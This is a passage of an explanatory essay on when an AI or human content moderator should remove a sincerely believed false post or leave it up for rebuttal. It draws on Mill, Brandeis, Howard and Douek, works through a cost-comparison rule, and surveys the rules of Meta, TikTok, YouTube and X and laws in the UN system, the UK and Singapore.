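# When an AI Moderator Should Remove a Sincere Error and When It Should Leave It for Rebuttal

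## What a sincere error is and what a moderator can do with it

Content moderation is deciding which posts on a social media platform stay up, which come down, and which stay up with a warning or an answer attached. Much of it concerns scams, threats and pornography, where the poster generally knows what they are doing. But many people who post false claims believe them. A moderator can delete such a post or leave it up for somebody to answer. On the largest platforms, the moderator is now often a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots like ChatGPT.

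In these three invented examples, people post false claims that they believe. A parent writes in a neighbourhood group that measles cannot kill, although it does. On election day, a volunteer who misread a leaflet tells followers that the local polling station closes at seven, when it closes at eight. A man arguing about politics writes that murders nationwide doubled last year, but his chart covered a single city, and the official national count fell slightly.

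### What counts as a sincere error

A sincere error is a false or misleading claim posted by someone who believes it, whereas disinformation is a false claim spread by someone who knows it is false. The two can be worded identically. Suppose a party operative invents the seven o'clock closing time to keep the other side's voters at home, and the volunteer copies the post word for word, believing it. The operative's post is disinformation and the volunteer's is a sincere error. Platforms mostly talk about "misinformation", which usually covers both.

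Many people pass on claims without ever asking themselves whether they are true. They aren't lying, but they don't quite believe the claims either.

The definition includes the word "misleading" because of cases like the crime post. If the man had quoted the city's figure correctly but let readers take it for the country's, they would have believed something false even though every number in his post was right.

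Satire, opinions and unverifiable rumours can be mistaken for sincere errors. A satirist who writes that measles is "just a spicy freckle" doesn't expect anyone to believe it, though some reader eventually will, and may repost it in earnest. An opinion, such as "the government has lost control of crime", may lean on false beliefs but contains no figure that anyone could look up. An unverifiable rumour, such as "I heard two kids at the school have measles", might be true, and a moderator has no grounds for calling it an error until the school or a health office denies it.

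### The options

Removal means taking a post down so that nobody can see it. This stops the post from reaching anyone new but does nothing for the forty parents who had already read the measles post. It usually takes down the replies too, including the one from the nurse who explained what measles does to the lungs. The moderator also risks wrongful removal, which means taking down a post that was true, harmless or allowed by the policy.

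Demotion leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. The author may never find out, which is why people complain about "shadow-banning". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, summarizes its approach in one line as "remove violating content and reduce misinformation", where "reduce" presumably means something close to demotion.

Then there is rebuttal, which is any answer that leaves the post up and disputes it. Writers on free speech often call it counter-speech. It comes in several forms:

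- A label is a short tag from the platform or a fact-checker, such as "False information", often with a link.
- A community note is a short sourced comment that a user or an AI proposes. Other users rate it, and the platform shows it under the post once raters who usually disagree find it helpful. The scoring method that rewards this kind of agreement is the bridging algorithm. A note that has passed the rating threshold, so that everyone can see it, is a published note.
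- A reply is an ordinary answer in the thread, from a neighbour, a health agency or a bot.

Rating a note takes time, which matters little for the crime post and a great deal for the polling post.

The moderator can also do nothing. This is often sensible, since a wrong murder statistic with eleven readers may not be worth anyone's time, and other users can still reply. Platforms can combine options too, for instance by both labelling and demoting a post.

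Whether to remove a post is a separate decision from whether to penalise the account with a strike, a loss of advertising income, a suspension or a permanent ban. The two are easy to confuse because many platforms automatically attach a strike to a removal. Taking down the wrong closing time protects voters whether or not the volunteer lied, but suspending the volunteer only makes sense if the volunteer did something blameworthy or seems likely to do it again.

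### How an AI moderator works

Platforms have automated parts of this work for years, mostly with classifiers, which are programs that learn from many labelled examples to spot one type of content and then score each new post. TikTok, for example, has models for identifying guns. One of its moderators told the Independent that these models will flag a hand making the shape of a gun (the reporting also appears in GMX's *TikTok announces major redundancies amid AI content moderation push*).

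An AI moderator is a language model that reads a post and a written policy and decides what happens to the post. Suppose two users report the volunteer's message about the polling station. The platform's software gathers the text, any image, and whatever context its designers chose to include: the thread above it, the name of the group, the date, the country, perhaps the account's history. If there is little context, the model has to rely mostly on the words. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes one such case. The British fact-checking charity had posted educational material about misinformation on TikTok, and an automated system appears to have flagged it based on keywords or themes alone, without accounting for its purpose.

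A policy prompt is the platform's written rules, given to a language model as instructions. A simple one might read, "Remove posts that give a wrong time, place or method for voting. Label false claims about public statistics if an official source contradicts them. Leave satire alone." Real policies, such as Meta's misinformation rules, are much longer and include definitions and exceptions. A policy prompt is easier to change than a classifier because a policy team can edit a sentence instead of preparing a new set of labelled examples.

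The model then compares the post with the rules and produces a label ("false voting information"), a reason ("the post gives 7 p.m.; the official page gives 8 p.m.") and an action ("remove"). To give a reliable reason, the model needs a source for the official closing time. A model will have learned from its training data that measles kills, but it is much less likely to have learned the opening hours of one polling station or a crime figure published last week, so the system needs to look those up or have them in the context. The same model also generates the reason as text, which may not match the process that produced the label.

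Ordinary software carries out the action, or passes the case to a person if the stakes are high or the model's answer seems unreliable. When to involve a person is still an open question. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asks for views on routing cases to human reviewers in its call for comments, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system for this research.

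After that, the author can appeal. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people write the policies, users can still appeal, and people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. It also says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the system only once it consistently performs better than current methods.

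The model's answers depend on more than the written policy. Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past appeal decisions, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). A model trained this way can reproduce the reviewers' habits, including any habit of treating an honest mistake about a polling station as deliberate deception.

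### How far the shift has gone

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI in its enforcement "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools were built on large language models. The early results that Meta (2026) published with the announcement covered scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation, but not false claims made by people who believe them.

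The change seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models had already taken over about half of Meta's human review requests, and that the company planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to a summary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026).

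Those numbers changed a little as other outlets repeated them. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presented a share of review requests for certain content as a share of employees. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dated the 50% shift to 2025, whereas 凤凰网科技 put it in 2026, which fits better with Bloomberg's report in March that Meta had only recently begun testing the tools. All of these accounts rely on one article, so their agreement on the main figure does not further confirm it. Still, none of them reports that Meta denied the figure. According to heise online, Meta did deny that its motive was to save money, and pointed to internal tests in which the models made fewer mistakes than people.

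The half is a share of "human review requests", meaning cases that would otherwise have gone to a person, so the figure presumably leaves out everything that older classifiers settled by themselves. The review requests are also likely to be the harder cases, where a person might have read a sincere error sympathetically.

By November, some Meta employees were saying that human moderation was badly understaffed. They told the Guardian that certain teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also complained of wrongful removals, especially in languages other than English. Meta rejected the criticism.

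TikTok has been cutting human moderators since at least October 2024, when it laid off hundreds of people worldwide as it moved towards AI moderation. The Star's *ByteDance's TikTok cuts hundreds of jobs in shift towards AI content moderation* (2024) reports that Reuters' sources put the number in Malaysia above 700, while the company put it below 500. GMX reports that more than 400 trust and safety staff left the London office in 2025. The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026) covers another round in July 2026, which affected Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, cites an August report by the New York Times that 250 jobs would go in Nashville, including moderators' jobs.

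The Dublin cuts are the best documented, because The Irish Times (2026) saw internal correspondence. TikTok put 667 jobs at risk, most of them in trust and safety, and planned 321 new roles, for a net loss of about 300 or somewhat more. The work was to go to "automated" systems, TikTok offices in other countries and outside vendors. One employee had noticed a marked increase in the use of AI but doubted that it was the main reason for the cuts. TikTok's layoffs are therefore weak evidence of how many decisions AI has taken over, since some of those jobs have moved to other people.

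TikTok's own statistic is more direct, though it measures something else, the automated share of removals. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. That share includes whatever the older classifiers caught and leaves out every video that a moderator looked at and left alone. Neither TikTok's figure nor Meta's separates false claims from spam or nudity, so nobody can tell from them how many sincere errors a language model now judges.

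Few people seem to expect the trend toward automated moderation to reverse. Early in the Covid pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal. Six years later, the group's York and McSherry (2026) treat it as permanent in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, saw real potential in it, including fewer wrongful removals, provided Meta's plans meet their goals.

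### What the decision turns on

For a human or AI moderator, the decision depends on whether the claim is false, how harmful it is, how soon a rebuttal can arrive, and whether sincerity should count.

A moderator needs only one official page to check whether the polling station claim is false. The crime figure is harder to check because it depends on the year, the territory and what the police count as murder.

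The three posts also differ in harm and timing. A parent who believes that measles cannot kill may skip a vaccination, and a child may die as a result. In an ordinary month, a doctor or a neighbour has time to answer first, but in the middle of an outbreak there may not be time. Losing a vote is less serious than losing a life, but a voter who turns up at half past seven the next day cannot get the vote back, and a correction that arrives overnight is useless. Imminent harm means physical harm, or loss of a vote, that is likely to happen before an answer can reach the people affected. The murder figure may worsen a reader's view of the country or of a party, but there is no deadline for correcting it.

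It is unclear whether sincerity should affect the decision to remove a post. A voter who trusts the wrong voting time loses the same vote whether the author was mistaken or lying, which suggests that sincerity should affect only the penalty. But a person who made an honest mistake might fix it if told, and a liar presumably won't, so sincerity could also be a reason to try rebuttal first. Either way, a moderator has to infer sincerity from a few lines of text and an account history, and the volunteer's post and the operative's are word for word the same.

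## Arguments from principle and a rule for weighing the costs

Most classic arguments about false speech concern governments, which can fine and jail people. A platform can't, and someone who loses a post can usually say the same thing elsewhere. But the main reasons for answering an error instead of silencing it concern what readers lose when the error disappears, and readers can lose the same things when a platform removes it.

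### The case for answering

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody should silence an opinion, even one they are sure is false. His first reason was that they might be wrong. He expected the objection that governments also act on fallible judgments when they raise taxes or go to war. He answered that relying on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to forbid such attempts. In his view, people are entitled to be confident in a belief only if others are free to prove it wrong.

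A platform that defers to an official source will repeat that source's mistakes until the source corrects them. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek recounts in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that Facebook banned ads for medical masks in March 2020, during the Covid pandemic, to stop profiteering. Many experts began recommending masks, but Facebook did not relax the ban until June, shortly after the World Health Organization changed its guidance.

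Mill's second reason was that a false opinion often contains part of the truth. The crime post is an example, since murders in that city did double. If a moderator deletes the post, readers lose the true figure for the city along with the false one for the country. A note can correct the national figure and leave the city figure in place.

He also thought that people who never hear a truth challenged come to hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it, and eventually forget what it means. In a town where vaccination has made measles rare, many parents could repeat that measles is dangerous but couldn't say what it does. The nurse in the neighbourhood group explained what it does because somebody had posted the error.

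This is a weak defence of the polling post. Mill made an exception for mathematics, where there is nothing to be said on the wrong side, and poll closing times are much the same. Debating whether the doors shut at seven or eight does not help any voter understand elections better. His first reason still has a little force, because an official page can be out of date.

Mill's argument also depends on readers seeing the rebuttal. He wrote that facts and arguments must be brought before the mind to affect it, and that errors harden into prejudices when people attend to only one side. He conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans worse, but he expected it to help calmer bystanders.

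The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis added a condition about time. If there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, he wrote, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". This comes from his separate opinion in a 1927 case, excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Whitney v. California*. The Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction under a California law against groups that advocated political change through crime or violence, after she attended a meeting to organise a branch of the Communist Party. Brandeis agreed with the result, but his opinion became much more famous than the majority's.

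Brandeis required the harm to be serious as well as urgent, and the fear of it to be reasonable ("Men feared witches and burnt women"). He imagined a society that teaches walkers they have a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland. He thought the state could not make attending its meetings a felony, even if they were about to cause some trespassing. By these tests, the crime post should stay up and the election-day polling post is a candidate for removal. The harm from the measles post is serious, but urgent only during an outbreak.

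In a less quoted part of the opinion, Brandeis considered California's declaration that its law was needed immediately to preserve the peace. He held that this created only a presumption, and that a defendant could still argue that there had been no emergency. A platform's policy prompt might similarly list every wrong voting time as an emergency. That would be a sensible default, but if the volunteer had posted the wrong closing time three weeks before the election, there would have been plenty of time to answer.

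### The case against relying on answers

Even when there is time to rebut a post, most of its readers may never see the rebuttal. The forty parents who read the measles post at breakfast may not come back to the thread for the nurse's reply. The platform's ranking can make this worse. The philosopher Jeffrey Howard (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Social Media* that when algorithms amplify dangerous speech, they increase its audience and also crowd out speech that might have answered it. Defenders of rebuttal can reply that a platform, unlike a speaker in a town square, can attach the answer to the post. But this helps only the readers who arrive after the answer is attached.

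Relying on rebuttal can also leave the answering to the people the speech targets. The Spoke's *More Speech To Remedy Harmful Speech*, an essay from Wellesley College, describes a white man yelling racist epithets at Christine, a woman of colour, as she walks to the subway on her way to work. It would be odd to tell Christine that the remedy is for her to argue with him. *Can “More Speech” Counter Ignorant Speech?* (Lepoutre, 2019) reviews this objection and two related ones, that the targets of hateful speech rarely answer it and that listeners may not take them seriously when they do. Sincere errors can put people in the same position. If a neighbour honestly believes that a refugee family brought measles to the school, the job of posting the vaccination records shouldn't fall to the family.

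Defenders of counter-speech answer that somebody else can do the job. Lepoutre describes proposals for the state to do it through politicians' statements, school syllabuses, monuments and grants to civil rights groups. On a platform, the job could go to fact-checkers, volunteer note writers or an AI. This seems right, though some readers will distrust an official answer more than one from the family.

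One objection to rebuttal is that it can spread the claim it answers. Suppose a public figure says that members of some group, the Xs, are lazy parasites. The remark brings the connection between Xs and laziness readily to listeners' minds and makes the question an acceptable topic of conversation. Someone who replies "Xs are not lazy parasites" repeats the connection and gets everyone discussing whether Xs are lazy. The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan, whose work Lepoutre builds on, compares trying to undo this with more talk to trying to "unring a bell". Lepoutre argues that ordinary political misinformation is sticky in the same way.

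Lepoutre thinks better counter-speech can reduce the problem. A negative answer denies the false claim ("It is not true that polls close at 7 p.m."), while a positive one states the truth without repeating the falsehood ("Polls close at 8 p.m."). He also wants more thought about timing, since an election office that posts the hours in the morning may not need to correct anyone that evening. In a reply to critics, Lepoutre (2023) acknowledges that some of them doubt salience is what makes misinformation hard to answer. If they are right, rewording the correction will do less good than he hopes. Either way, experiments are a better guide than philosophy to how much a denial spreads a claim.

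These objections don't show that removal works better. In *Hate Speech in Public Discourse*, Lepoutre calls his position a "pessimistic defense" of counter-speech. He prefers counter-speech to bans on hate speech but accepts that the objections should temper optimism about it. *Counterspeech* (Cepollaro, Lepoutre and Simpson, 2023) also warns that well-meaning answers can easily backfire, and treats the question of when they work as a subject for research.

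Howard makes a more direct case for removal. He compares a platform that learns of a dangerous post to someone who can pull a drowning stranger from a pond with little sacrifice, and so has a duty to do it. He thinks this duty of rescue justifies taking down dangerous posts after somebody reports them, but not much more, since people who must rescue a drowning child need not hire a team of lifeguards. He adds an argument about complicity to support a duty to look for such posts. A parking garage company that refuses to install lights shares responsibility for the muggings it could have foreseen, and a platform that gives dangerous speakers a space without taking reasonable precautions shares responsibility for the foreseeable harm they cause. The company doesn't have to close the garage, though, because the public needs somewhere to park.

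Howard's list of dangerous speech includes misinformation that invents a threat or denies a real one, which covers the measles post. Campbell (2026) goes further and argues that platforms have a duty to remove misinformation, defined broadly as anything false or misleading. He argues that misinformation harms people's well-being, democratic institutions and the information environment, and that badly designed choices on the platforms also cause harm. Under his definition, platforms would also have to remove the crime post and an enormous number of others.

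A defender of rebuttal can accept most of Howard's argument and still favor leaving many posts up. The duty of rescue requires the platform to deal with the danger. If a prominent note ensures that nobody skips a vaccination, the platform has met that duty and also kept the discussion. So the disagreement is partly about facts, namely how many readers see the note, how soon they see it, and how many change what they do.

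### What sincerity changes

A voter who stays home because a post gave the wrong closing time loses their vote whether the poster lied or made a mistake, so sincerity seems to matter for punishment but not for removal. Howard's account supports this distinction, since he treats deleting a post as a way to protect possible victims, not to penalize the author. A moderator can therefore remove the volunteer's post without accusing the volunteer of anything, and ought to say so in the notice.

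Sincere errors pose a problem for the argument about complicity. On Howard's definition, a platform can be complicit only if somebody else is committing a wrong, and it isn't obvious that a volunteer who misread a leaflet has wronged anyone. Howard could reply that endangering people is wrong even when done innocently. The duty of rescue doesn't have this problem because it applies even when nobody has done wrong, as when a child is drowning after an accidental fall.

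Some people would go further and say that good faith should protect a post from removal as well as its author from punishment. Mill gives them two reasons. He thought people need to hear an opinion from those who "actually believe" it and defend it in earnest, not only in summary from teachers who reject it. He also observed that people suppress facts and misstate their opponents' views in good faith so often that calling it culpable is rarely justified. Human-rights law also protects erroneous opinions. Someone who believes a false claim may, after seeing the evidence, correct it in front of followers who trust them.

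These reasons apply well to the parent and to the man with the crime chart, who have views to defend and could learn something from the replies. They hardly apply to the volunteer, who wants people to vote and, if honest, would want the post gone after learning the right time. Good faith also can't be a complete defence, because the party operative would claim it too. It seems most reasonable to treat good faith as a reason against removal, but one that a large enough harm can outweigh.

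### From single posts to error rates

So far we have considered what to do with one post at a time, which Douek thinks is the wrong way to think about large platforms. She calls this older approach "posts-as-trumps", after the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea that rights trump other interests. It is inspired by American free speech law, and a moderator who follows it removes a post only if it falls into one of a few forbidden categories.

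Douek argues that platforms have in practice moved to proportionality and probability. Proportionality means weighing speech against other interests, demanding a stronger reason for a heavier restriction, and choosing the least restrictive measure that works. It explains why a platform might label a post, demote it or limit its sharing rather than delete it or leave it alone. If the only question is whether a post belongs in a forbidden category, a label looks like reluctance to enforce the rule.

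Platforms have to consider the probability of error because they moderate so many posts. Facebook acted on more than 105 million pieces of content in the last quarter of 2020, not counting spam and fake accounts, which is over a million a day. If just 1% of those actions were mistaken, Facebook would have made more than 10,000 mistakes a day. At a given level of technology, a platform that wants to miss fewer bad posts has to delete more good ones. The automated systems that screened mask ads made both kinds of error, blocking volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers while letting scammers' ads through. Douek concludes that platforms should decide openly which errors they prefer and how many they will accept.

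One objection to balancing is that speech and safety can't be measured on the same scale. Justice Antonin Scalia compared such balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Douek replies that critics exaggerate both this problem and the certainty that fixed categories provide, since somebody had to weigh the same interests to draw the categories. She is more sympathetic to the objection that private companies have no mandate to weigh these interests and no particular skill at it. A person whose true post was removed may also find little comfort in the average error rate. But no court system guarantees a correct verdict either, and burdens of proof exist partly to decide who bears the mistakes.

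Economists have modelled how the choice of procedure affects these errors. Chang, Segura and Zhang (2024), in *Decentralizing Content Moderation*, imagine a dispute between a user whom a post harms and a user who values it. They compare four procedures:

- The platform decides alone, which has the lowest procedural cost.
- Users flag posts for the platform to judge.
- Each side can answer the other's notice, as in US copyright disputes. This "counter-notice" procedure does best at avoiding the removal of posts that should stay.
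- Users vote, which does best at avoiding the opposite error.

Chang and colleagues then look for the best procedure. If errors were all that mattered, it would be repeated rounds of counter-notice, much like the arguments between editors on Wikipedia's talk pages. The person with more at stake holds out longer, which reveals how much they care. Once the burden of arguing is included, the best procedure for users is an immediate central decision, like a spam filter's, based on average harm and average value.

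The model fits sincere errors imperfectly. A parent who is certain that measles cannot kill might hold out for weeks, which would show how strongly they feel but not whether they are right. Voters misled by the wrong closing time won't file a notice, because they don't know it's wrong. Still, one round of counter-notice would take an AI moderator little effort. Unless the polls were about to close, it could send the volunteer the official page and ask for a correction before doing anything else.

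Kominers and Shapiro (2024), in *Robust Content Moderation*, ask when moderation changes what people do. In their model, a sender posts a message, a moderator can block, flag or alter it, and a reader decides how to act. They call a change robust if the sender and reader cannot undo it by behaving differently, and they prove that a moderator can make a robust change only by removing information. A flag isn't robust because the reader can ignore it. In their vaccine example, a reader who thinks the poster is informed and the moderator isn't will prefer to act on the post.

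Deletion can also fail. If the post contained no real information about vaccine safety, deleting it takes no information away, and the reader can go on avoiding the vaccine. Robustness is a very demanding standard, and a note that half of readers believe still helps that half. But the result is a good reason not to assume that either deletion or a note works perfectly. The paper also finds that a moderator can make a new outcome possible by adding information, such as a note with the official closing time. This is a sensible aim when readers trust the moderator to know something the sender doesn't.

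### A rule for comparing the costs

Douek's approach suggests comparing the expected cost of each option. Suppose a moderator must choose now between deleting a post for good and leaving it up until a rebuttal appears. The costs are in arbitrary units, and the comparison needs these quantities:

- p is the chance that the post is false.
- h is the harm that each view does if the post is false.
- V is the total number of views the post will get from now on if it stays up.
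- A is the number of those views that come after the rebuttal appears.
- r is the share of the later harm that the rebuttal prevents.
- w is the loss from deleting a true post.
- c is the cost of deleting an honest mistake, such as the lost discussion and an author who feels silenced and learns nothing.

If the post is false and nobody answers it, it does h·V of harm. A rebuttal prevents a share r of the harm from the last A views, which is r·h·A. Subtracting this and multiplying by the chance that the post is false gives:

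Cost of leaving = p·h·(V − r·A)

If the moderator deletes the post immediately, nobody else sees it, so the rule counts no harm to readers. But there is a chance of 1 − p that the post was true, which costs w, and a chance of p that it was an honest mistake, which costs c:

Cost of removing = (1 − p)·w + p·c

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p = 0.9, h = 0.001, V = 100,000, r = 0.5, w = 200 and c = 50. Removing the post costs 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 50 = 65.

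If the note appears after 80% of the views, A is 20,000 and leaving the post up costs 0.9 × 0.001 × (100,000 − 10,000) = 81, so the moderator should remove it. If the note appears after 10% of the views, A is 90,000 and leaving the post up costs 0.9 × 0.001 × (100,000 − 45,000) = 49.5, so the moderator should leave it up. The decision changes only because the note appears sooner. The two options cost the same when the note appears after about 44% of the views.

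Changing the harm per view tenfold in either direction gives a different picture:

| Harm per view (h) | Leave, note after 80% of views | Leave, note after 10% of views | Remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 8.1 | 4.95 | 65 |
| 0.001 | 81 | 49.5 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 810 | 495 | 65 |

In the top row, the moderator should leave the post up even if no note ever comes, because the harm would total only 9. In the bottom row, the moderator should remove it even if a note is ready at once, because a note that prevents half the harm would still leave harm of 450. With these inputs, the note's timing matters only when h is between about 0.0007 and 0.0014. A more persuasive note widens this range, and one that prevented 90% of later harm would raise the upper limit to about 0.0072.

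The crime post probably belongs near the top of the table and the election-day polling post near the bottom. Brandeis would have said something similar, but he treated urgency and seriousness as separate tests, whereas under this rule a very large harm can justify removal even when a decent answer is coming.

Sincerity affects the result through c. If the author is lying, c is roughly zero and removal has a cost of only 20. When the note would arrive early, the moderator should therefore delete a lying author's post but leave an honest author's post up. When the note would arrive late, the moderator should delete both. If the moderator can't tell whether the author is sincere, it should multiply c by the chance that they are. With an early note, leaving the post up then has the lower cost only if that chance is above about 66%.

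Demoting a post might do less harm than either removing it or leaving it for rebuttal. Facebook has said that it cuts the views of fact-checked stories by 80%. If a platform could do this from the start for the post with the late note, and restored its normal reach once the note appeared, the 80,000 early views would fall to 16,000 and the expected harm would be 23.4. Demoting a post that turns out to be true also does harm, but that harm would have to exceed 41.6 before removal became the better choice.

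### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up costs without accounting for who bears them. A platform could have a low average cost even if most of its wrongful removals affected speakers of one language. It could also set w higher for celebrities because they complain more effectively, and so be more lenient with the people who have the largest audiences. Even when applied honestly, the rule will look unfair to some authors. If two people post the same false murder figure and one has two hundred times as many readers, the rule may remove only the more popular post.

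The rule also leaves out trust. It treats each decision separately, but a reader who has seen several true posts disappear may stop believing the notes, which would lower r for every later post. Wihbey, Kopec and Sandler, in *Informational Quality Labeling on Social Media*, argue that platforms should judge labels by whether users get better at assessing sources and claims, not only by whether false claims spread less. A good note on the crime post might teach readers to check which territory a statistic covers, and that benefit would extend to posts the moderator never sees.

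The rule's most serious omission is that it doesn't say who estimates p. Removal is the better option only if p is above about 83% in the late-note example, or about 98% in the early-note one. A model that estimates p at 90% when the evidence supports 80% would wrongly remove the late-note post. Mill would add that h is no safer to estimate, because how harmful an opinion is can be as disputable as whether it is true. Replies can expose a bad estimate while a post is up, but after a removal the author may be the only person able to challenge it.

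## How platforms, laws and the Oversight Board treat good-faith falsehoods

A moderator can't estimate falsity and harm from scratch for every post, so platforms make some of these estimates in advance by listing claims to remove. Platforms rarely consider whether the poster believed a listed claim, but belief matters a great deal in criminal law.

### Meta's rules

Meta's *Misinformation*, the standard that now covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, opens with an argument against banning false claims in general. Meta can list the kinds of graphic violence it prohibits, and people can follow that list even if they disagree with it. It can't write a similar list for misinformation, because facts change, people know different things, and Meta lacks perfect information. Users wouldn't know what a general ban required them to avoid, and Meta couldn't enforce it. The company also accepts that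 people share information "that they believe to be true, but others consider incomplete or misleading".

This helps explain why Meta leaves most sincere errors up, but it isn't a defence that a user can raise. Meta removes false claims in these categories whether or not the poster believed them:

- **Physical harm.** These are claims that expert partners consider likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or injury. The category includes "unverifiable rumours", so Meta can remove a post that nobody has shown to be false.
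- **Health.** Meta lists specific false claims about vaccines, and also removes dangerous "miracle cures" such as bleach and some false claims made during public health emergencies.
- **Voting and the census.** This covers wrong dates, places, times and methods, and false claims about who can take part.

The parent's measles post is very close to one of Meta's examples, "Don't worry about whether you get measles, it can't be fatal." Meta says moderators need additional information or context to enforce this entry, but doesn't specify what kind.

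Meta's policy is to remove vaccine claims that health authorities consider false and likely to contribute directly to "imminent vaccine refusals". A refusal at next Tuesday's appointment is imminent even if the child doesn't encounter measles for years, so the word "imminent" restricts Meta much less here than it seems to. Meta can remove the parent's post in an ordinary month, when Brandeis would probably have thought there was time to answer it. This has some merit, since the nurse may not reply before Tuesday.

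The rule on voting times clearly covers the volunteer's polling post, and it applies the same way on election day and three weeks earlier.

No removal category fits the crime post. According to Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, outside the United States a fact-checker can rate the post false, and Meta then labels it and may demote it. In the United States, users can add a community note. Fact-checkers concentrate on viral hoaxes, so they probably won't respond to a misleading chart with few readers.

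The choice between removal and a note also affects the penalty. An account that repeatedly shares removable claims can lose reach or advertising, or be removed from the platform, even if its owner is an honest, worried parent. A note has no such effect. Meta promised in *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025) that notes would not affect who can see a post or how widely people can share it.

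Moderation rules can protect sincere posters because of how they word a claim, even when believing it is no defense. The Oversight Board's *Removal of COVID-19 misinformation*, an opinion from April 2023, describes the exceptions that Meta's moderators applied to pandemic claims. Questions such as "Do vaccines cause autism?" could stay up, as could satire, complaints about government policy, and personal stories that identified a specific person and made no categorical claim or call to action. These exceptions leave room for people who are unsure or describing their own lives, but liars can also use them by phrasing a claim as a question.

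### YouTube, TikTok and X

Among the other large platforms, TikTok had the most explicit rules about intent in 2025. It prohibited misinformation that could cause significant harm, regardless of the poster's intent, so it would have treated the volunteer and the party operative the same way.

YouTube's election policy covered content that aimed to mislead voters about the time, place or means of voting, and false claims that could materially discourage people from voting. Read literally, the first part doesn't cover the volunteer's post, because the volunteer wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The second part also fits badly, because telling people to arrive before seven doesn't discourage them from voting, even though it may cause some of them to miss their chance to vote. X prohibited using the service for the purpose of manipulating or interfering in elections, and gave misleading people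 about when, where or how to vote as an example. The volunteer's post fits that example, although the volunteer had no intention of manipulating or interfering in the election.

Human moderators can probably cope with this sort of wording by treating a wrong voting time as evidence of bad intent. A language model given the same wording as its policy prompt may do that too, or it may classify the volunteer's post as sincere and leave it up. TikTok's wording avoids the problem because it doesn't require the model to infer intent.

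The platforms differed more on health. YouTube removed some medical claims that contradicted health authorities and carried a serious risk of harm, and TikTok prohibited harmful medical misinformation, including about vaccines. X stopped enforcing its rule on Covid misinformation in November 2022 and had no general health rule, so it would have left the measles post up for a note or a reply to correct. None of the three had a removal rule that clearly covered the crime post.

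### What the law asks about knowledge

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, concluded in its General Comment No. 34 (2011) that the treaty does not permit general bans on expressing an erroneous opinion or an incorrect interpretation of past events. It also urged states to consider not penalising people who publish untrue statements about public figures in error but without malice.

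The treaty doesn't protect every sincere error. States can restrict speech through a clear law if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a purpose such as protecting public health or the rights of others. A narrow rule against false voting times could meet that test, but a law against "false opinions" could not. The treaty doesn't bind companies, but Meta has voluntarily committed to UN principles on business and human rights, so the Oversight Board applies similar tests to it.

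The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, intending it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience, without a reasonable excuse. The parent and the volunteer have not committed this offence because they believed what they wrote.

The party operative may also be safe from this offence, because the operative knows the closing time is false but intends people to lose a vote, which is neither a psychological nor a physical harm. British election law covers this case with an offence of undue influence, which includes acts designed to deceive people about the administration of an election and, like the first offence, excludes honest mistakes.

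The Act also requires a platform deciding whether a post is illegal to ask whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offence, including the mental ones. The wording of the polling post can't provide those grounds, so the platform would need other evidence, for example that the operative had already seen the correct time.

Singapore separates correction from punishment. Under its Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA), a minister can act against a false statement of fact if they think doing so is in the public interest. A statement counts as false if it is even partly misleading, so the crime post would qualify.

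The minister can order the author to publish a correction alongside the original, which amounts to compulsory rebuttal. The minister can instead order the author to take the statement down, or order a platform to block it for users in Singapore. Authors can receive these orders even if they had no reason to think the statement was false. The main criminal offence, by contrast, requires that the person knew or had reason to believe that the statement was false and likely to cause one of several listed harms, such as damage to public health or influence on an election. An individual convicted of it faces up to five years in prison and a fine of S$50,000.

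This is roughly the distinction Howard's argument supported, that sincerity matters to whether a speaker should be punished but not to whether readers should be protected. Sincerity doesn't fully protect a speaker from punishment, however, because the phrase "had reason to believe" can cover a careless person as well as a liar, and refusing to comply with an order is itself an offence.

Ministers first used the law on 25 November 2019 and had used it in four cases by 16 December, each time ordering a correction. All four cases concerned opposition politicians, an opposition party or a website critical of the government. They illustrate the danger of letting a government minister judge claims about the government, although some of the statements may well have been false, and four early cases don't show how ministers have used the law since. An author can go to court only after asking the minister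 to reconsider, and generally has to comply in the meantime.

### The Oversight Board on removing health claims

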